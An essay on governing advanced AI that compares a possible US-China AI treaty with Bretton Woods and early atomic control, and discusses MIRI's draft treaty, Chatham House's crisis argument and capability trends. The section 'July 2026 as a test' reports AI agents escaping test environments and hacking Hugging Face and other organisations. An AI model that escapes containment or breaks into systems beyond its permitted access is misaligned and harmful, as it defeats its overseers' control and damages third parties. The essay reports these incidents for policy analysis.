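The wartime allies had lived through the same depression and were fighting the same enemies. Fear of AI is widespread, but much of it concerns harm that has not happened yet. In September 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Two days earlier, Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reported that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, considered voluntary self-regulation by companies nowhere near sufficient.

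In Washington, this fear competes with the fear of losing to China. Finkel's *Can Trump and Xi cooperate to guide humanity through the AI revolution?* reports that Trump dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a hoax and described proposals for a slowdown as a plot that would benefit China. Xi sounded more concerned in Shenzhen. He told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

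A shared aim this general is worth having, but it does little to help negotiators reach an agreement. Stalin agreed to the idea of international atomic control in December 1945, but the talks deadlocked over inspection and the order of the steps.

### A draft treaty from outside government

White and Keynes had drafts ready two years before Bretton Woods. Scher and colleagues have written one for advanced AI, complete with the text of an example agreement and a plan for introducing it in stages. It is meant to stop anyone from creating artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They accept that this could take decades. The main terms are:

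- An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and checks.
- Nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that a computer performs. Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would need neither.
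- Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use.
- Members would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- Export controls, sanctions and visa bans would put pressure on states that stayed out. As a last resort, members would disrupt a dangerous project themselves.

The upper limit is low enough to rule out training some models that already exist. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. Developers could not train another model with that much computation, though people could keep using existing ones.

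Scher and colleagues' draft avoids Baruch's dispute over the veto, because neither government could outvote the other on a two-member council. But it would require far more of the United States than the UN Charter did. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that industry would bear costs, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the arrangement would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist.

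The draft's origin in a private institute is less of a handicap than it may look, since the State Department relied on papers from the Council on Foreign Relations during the war. But Hull had asked his own officials to plan a peace organisation, and a draft saves time only once somebody in power wants to use it.

### Two drafters and divided experts

The United States and China could draft an agreement between themselves, and other governments would find it hard to ignore. Britain and the United States settled most of the International Monetary Fund's text this way, but they were allies who agreed on most of their aims, and Britain needed American money. The American and Chinese governments look more like the United States and the Soviet Union, whose disagreements deadlocked the UN Atomic Energy Commission.

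AI experts agree less than the economists of 1943 did. White and Keynes argued over how much a country could borrow from a fund, but they agreed that there should be one. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Somebody who puts the chance at 10 per cent may well want a halt to AI development, while somebody who puts it at 1 per cent may prefer tests and licences.

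Experts have not agreed on how to measure the danger either. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, appealed to such uncertainty when he told the Security Council in September that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand," as quoted in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

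### Votes in Congress

If all 100 senators voted, 34 could defeat a treaty. A statute like the Fund's would not need a two-thirds majority, although under the Senate's present rules 41 senators can usually keep a bill from reaching a vote.

There is some pressure for action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, saying this "can't wait until 2027". One member's appeal is far less support than the 360 votes for the Fulbright resolution in 1943, and Ansari has no counterpart to Arthur Vandenberg to bring over the other party. Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation" makes the task harder, whereas Roosevelt and Truman asked Congress to approve the postwar institutions.

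A president can do a lot without Congress, including setting up a channel for reporting incidents, but a later president can undo it just as easily. In 2021, governments agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, but Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement when he returned to office.

### Private owners and hidden training runs

In 1944 the US Treasury already held about as much money as White wanted to put into the Fund. New York bankers strongly opposed the Fund, but officials did not depend on them to know how much gold the country had. The Treasury holds no comparable stock of advanced AI today. Private companies own most of the leading models and know most about how they fail.

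The public bodies that oversee AI have far fewer resources than the companies that develop it. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for its first two years. A major AI developer spends more than that in a week, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British research institute Chatham House. The paper adds that regulators mostly cannot test advanced models independently or compel companies to hand over their training data and test results.

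In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said they wanted to slow down. It was as if the leading bankers of 1945 had asked Congress for the Fund. IPS Journal points out that they were still rushing to build more powerful systems. The two facts are compatible, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors. The companies might therefore accept a common limit more readily than they would each adopt their own.

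Verification is the other problem without a close parallel at Bretton Woods. Members of the Fund could see one another's exchange rates every day. Scher and colleagues think large training runs would also be hard to hide, because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies make. Governments could look for them by combining sales records, satellite images and other open evidence, electricity use, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have to determine whether the chips were training a new model or only running an old one. Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers faced a similar difficulty with atomic plants.

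Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that China could accept outside access to its companies' training processes or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Counting chips would require less access, so it is the more promising place to start. But it would not help check promises about how armed forces use AI, because a chip count cannot show whether an officer really considered a target before approving it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work.

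### The Chatham House argument

Wilkinson and colleagues accept that cooperation is deadlocked. The United States prefers to shield its AI industry, China will not open its companies to inspection, middle-sized powers want access to the technology more than they want rules, and international bodies cannot enforce anything. They argue that better summits will not change this, but that a crisis might, by making the consequences of inaction too serious. The window would be short, and the outcome would depend on what governments had already prepared.

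They name four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to lasting rules:

- Framing: whether people understand the event as a shared international danger or as one company's failure.
- Authority: whether somebody can take decisions quickly, and whether others accept their right to do so.
- Pathways: whether laws, forums or emergency procedures already exist through which to act.
- Incentives: whether the main governments and companies still want the reforms once the alarm has passed.

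Their evidence comes from three crises, which they chose because the responses differed.

| Crisis | Harm | Response | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | More than $2 trillion in lost asset value, with banks failing in many countries | Central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers | Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 200,000 computers infected in a day, at a cost of about $8 billion | Companies and cyber agencies shared information informally | Some clarification of existing norms |
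| COVID-19 | 19 million to 36 million excess deaths | Governments mostly acted separately | A pandemic agreement with weak duties |

The size of a shock is a poor guide to how governments will respond. WannaCry was malicious software that locked computers and demanded payment. It spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already released a fix for, and a researcher stopped it by buying an internet domain name. Britain, where it had badly disrupted the health service, then centralised its response to such attacks. COVID-19 did vastly more harm but led to less cooperation than one might expect, because governments disputed the origin of the virus, many people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice.

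Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the most useful crisis would have a clear cause, hurt all the major powers equally, occur in a field with respected experts and fall under existing institutions. The financial crisis met all these conditions.

The cases support the argument for preparation better than they support the hope of binding rules. The Financial Stability Board started work quickly because it took over an older forum, but it cannot compel its members. UN experts had begun developing the norms on cyberattacks by 2015, two years before WannaCry. Chernobyl is a stronger case, though the paper mentions it only briefly. Five months after the reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted binding conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another respond to them. They worked through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had existed for 29 years.

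### Texts kept ready in a drawer

The paper's most direct link to the 1940s is its advice to write treaties before anyone is ready to sign them. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down gases called hydrofluorocarbons. An American-led draft had been ready for years before they were willing to adopt it.

They set three requirements for such a text. Governments should agree in advance on its purpose, main duties and language. The text should consist of modules, so that negotiators could use the part on biological weapons, say, without the part on finance. And it should rely as far as possible on bodies that can already monitor and enforce rules. Governments could also agree on "red lines" that would trigger a response if crossed.

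MIRI's draft meets the first requirement on paper, since it specifies who would decide, what they would ban and how they would check compliance. It meets the third less well, because no existing body tracks the world's AI chips.

Wilkinson and colleagues would leave the hardest questions about enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until governments were ready to bring the treaty into force. The experience of the 1940s gives reason for caution, because postponement worked for the International Monetary Fund, where one government could settle the remaining questions, but not for the Security Council's forces, where five had to agree. Any questions postponed in an AI treaty would later need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing. The paper's example, the Kigali Amendment, was also an easier case than AI because it added to a treaty on the ozone layer that governments had been operating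 for decades.

### July 2026 as a test

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into three outside organisations.

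The incidents changed the public discussion. Hermer, Britain's former attorney general, wrote in *When AI is subject to less regulation than your fridge* that the dangers of AI had begun to get wide attention only after the Hugging Face hack was disclosed and an Anthropic researcher resigned. The Finnish and Norwegian leaders who launched a joint call for control of advanced AI also cited the hack, according to the Romanian news report *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* from DCNews.

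Within four months governments had produced the following:

- After 70 days, 22 leaders asked companies for mandatory testing and asked UN members to explore a new institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them and that the call binds nobody.
- After 74 days, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

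The understanding on military decisions came after 129 days, just outside the four months. None of these measures limits what a company may build. It is also unclear whether the attack caused the American and Chinese steps, because the two governments had been talking about AI since 2024 and their treasury and economic officials already had a channel for discussing AI misuse.

This result counts against the simple belief that any alarming failure will bring binding rules, but it is a much weaker test of the Chatham House argument. Wilkinson and colleagues published their conditions in March, four months before the attack, so the incident can be judged against them without any suspicion that the crisis was declared too small afterwards to save the theory. The cause was fairly clear and cybersecurity has respected experts, but the other two of the four conditions were missing. The direct harm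 fell on one company instead of on every major power, and no international body was responsible for dealing with it. Under their argument, we would then expect talks and statements, which is roughly what happened. A fairer test would be an incident that stopped payments or electricity in both the United States and China. If governments responded to that with only another dialogue, it would be strong evidence against the theory.

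### How far AI could advance during a negotiation

Finkel cites METR's estimates that AI capability doubled every seven months from 2020 to 2024 and has doubled every four months since. METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If that length keeps doubling every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months.

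The Marshall Plan became law ten months after Marshall's speech. The Fund entered into force 45 months after White's first complete draft of March 1942.

| Doubling time | Growth in 10 months | Growth in 45 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2^2.5 = about 6-fold | 2^11.25 = about 2,400-fold |
| 7 months | 2^1.43 = about 2.7-fold | 2^6.43 = about 86-fold |

Suppose that negotiations open when AI can do tasks that take a person one eight-hour day. If the length of the tasks it can do doubles every four months, AI could do tasks of about a week by the end of negotiations as long as those for the Marshall Plan, and tasks of nearly ten working years by the end of negotiations as long as those for Bretton Woods. If the length doubles every seven months instead, the tasks at the end of the Bretton Woods period would take a person about four months.

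This is an illustration, not a forecast. Eleven doublings in a row is a lot to assume from a few years of data, and changing the doubling time by three months alters the 45-month result 28-fold. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody has properly measured even the beginning of such a path. Task length is also an imperfect guide to danger. Finally, the calculation assumes that developers continue at full speed while diplomats talk. The Korea Times article argues for an immediate slowdown so that governments would have time to build ways to check one another.

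Fixed numbers in a treaty could go out of date. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, then after 45 months a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what today takes about 13 times as many operations. Scher and colleagues therefore want members to be able to change the limits, and they keep the number of governments whose consent is needed small.

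### Could AI shorten the work?

AI that advances quickly might also help diplomats keep up, for example by speeding up drafting. If the drafters of the 1940s had finished their texts instantly, creating the UN would have taken 198 days instead of 743, and creating the International Monetary Fund 1,020 instead of 1,955. Those savings are upper limits, because officials spent much of the drafting period waiting for their governments to decide what they wanted.

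The most plausible gains from software are in reading and checking drafts. Delegates at Bretton Woods had about a day to study the finished text on the Bank, and a delegation of average size could not staff every committee. Software that translated drafts, compared clauses and explained their effects would have helped the small delegations most. It would also have helped Britain's only lawyer there.

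AI would have helped less with the arguments that took longest. Mikesell spent four days looking for a quota formula that a computer could now find in seconds, but France objected to ranking below China, and no formula could have changed that. AI could even lengthen a negotiation. The delegations at Atlantic City proposed some seventy amendments, and with AI they could have produced hundreds.

AI could plausibly speed up drafting, but the claim that it could bring governments to agree sooner needs separate proof. Direct evidence would have to come from comparing similar negotiations with and without AI tools, and the agreements of 2026 don't allow that comparison.

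### Starting with the willing, or before a crisis

Some governments would rather begin without waiting for the United States and China. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to oversee AI, which could start small and expand, as GATT did from 23 members and the International Energy Agency from 16. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also favours that model but told Politico that the body need not belong to the UN, so that nobody would reject it merely for being a UN body.

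If the United States and China hold 90 per cent of AI computing capacity, a coalition of all other countries would have only 10 per cent and could not stop a training run in Texas or Shanghai. It could still agree on tests, share incident reports and refuse to let untested models into its markets. Wilkinson and colleagues also point out that some middle-sized powers control important parts of the chip supply chain. Such cooperation would be a useful beginning, provided that members did not mistake it for control of the most capable systems.

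Others object to any plan that depends on a disaster. Finkel observes that governments that wait must hope for a shock bad enough to make them act but not catastrophic, and nobody can arrange that. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants a ban now instead of after another warning shot. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach second-best, so they would agree about what is desirable but disagree about what is possible. The IAEA shows that governments can build a serious institution without a recent breakdown, but it took almost four years and did not restrict the great powers' weapons.

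Some proposals also look beyond nuclear control. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, invoke the governance of infectious diseases as well as nuclear weapons, though COVID-19 makes disease governance an awkward model. An IPS Journal article recommends first deciding what an AI body must do, and suggests copying the OECD's convention against bribery. Under the convention, an independent technical team assesses each country, and members approve the result by "consensus minus one". If all the other members agree, they can approve a critical report over the objection of the country concerned, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution against itself. This process works for judging whether a country has adequate laws. It would be harder to apply to a secret training run, and few countries have an AI regulator whose officials could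 sit on such a body.

### The risk of lasting terms

When institutions are created quickly, the founders' mistakes can be hard to correct. The five governments that obtained a veto in 1945 still have it, because any change needs their consent. Wilkinson and colleagues find a milder version of this problem after 2008, when richer countries wrote most of the new financial rules and poorer ones had to accept them. MIRI's council would give the United States and China a similar privilege, perhaps for decades, over a technology that affects everyone.

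Negotiating slowly does not guarantee fairer terms or wider acceptance, however. Governments spent nine years drafting the Law of the Sea Convention, and the United States rejected it anyway. Giving the institution an end date, as Congress did with the Marshall Plan, might be a better safeguard. But if a ban on large training runs expired on a known day, developers could stockpile chips for the day after. If the ban continued until governments agreed to change it, any government that benefited from the original terms could keep them in place by refusing to agree.
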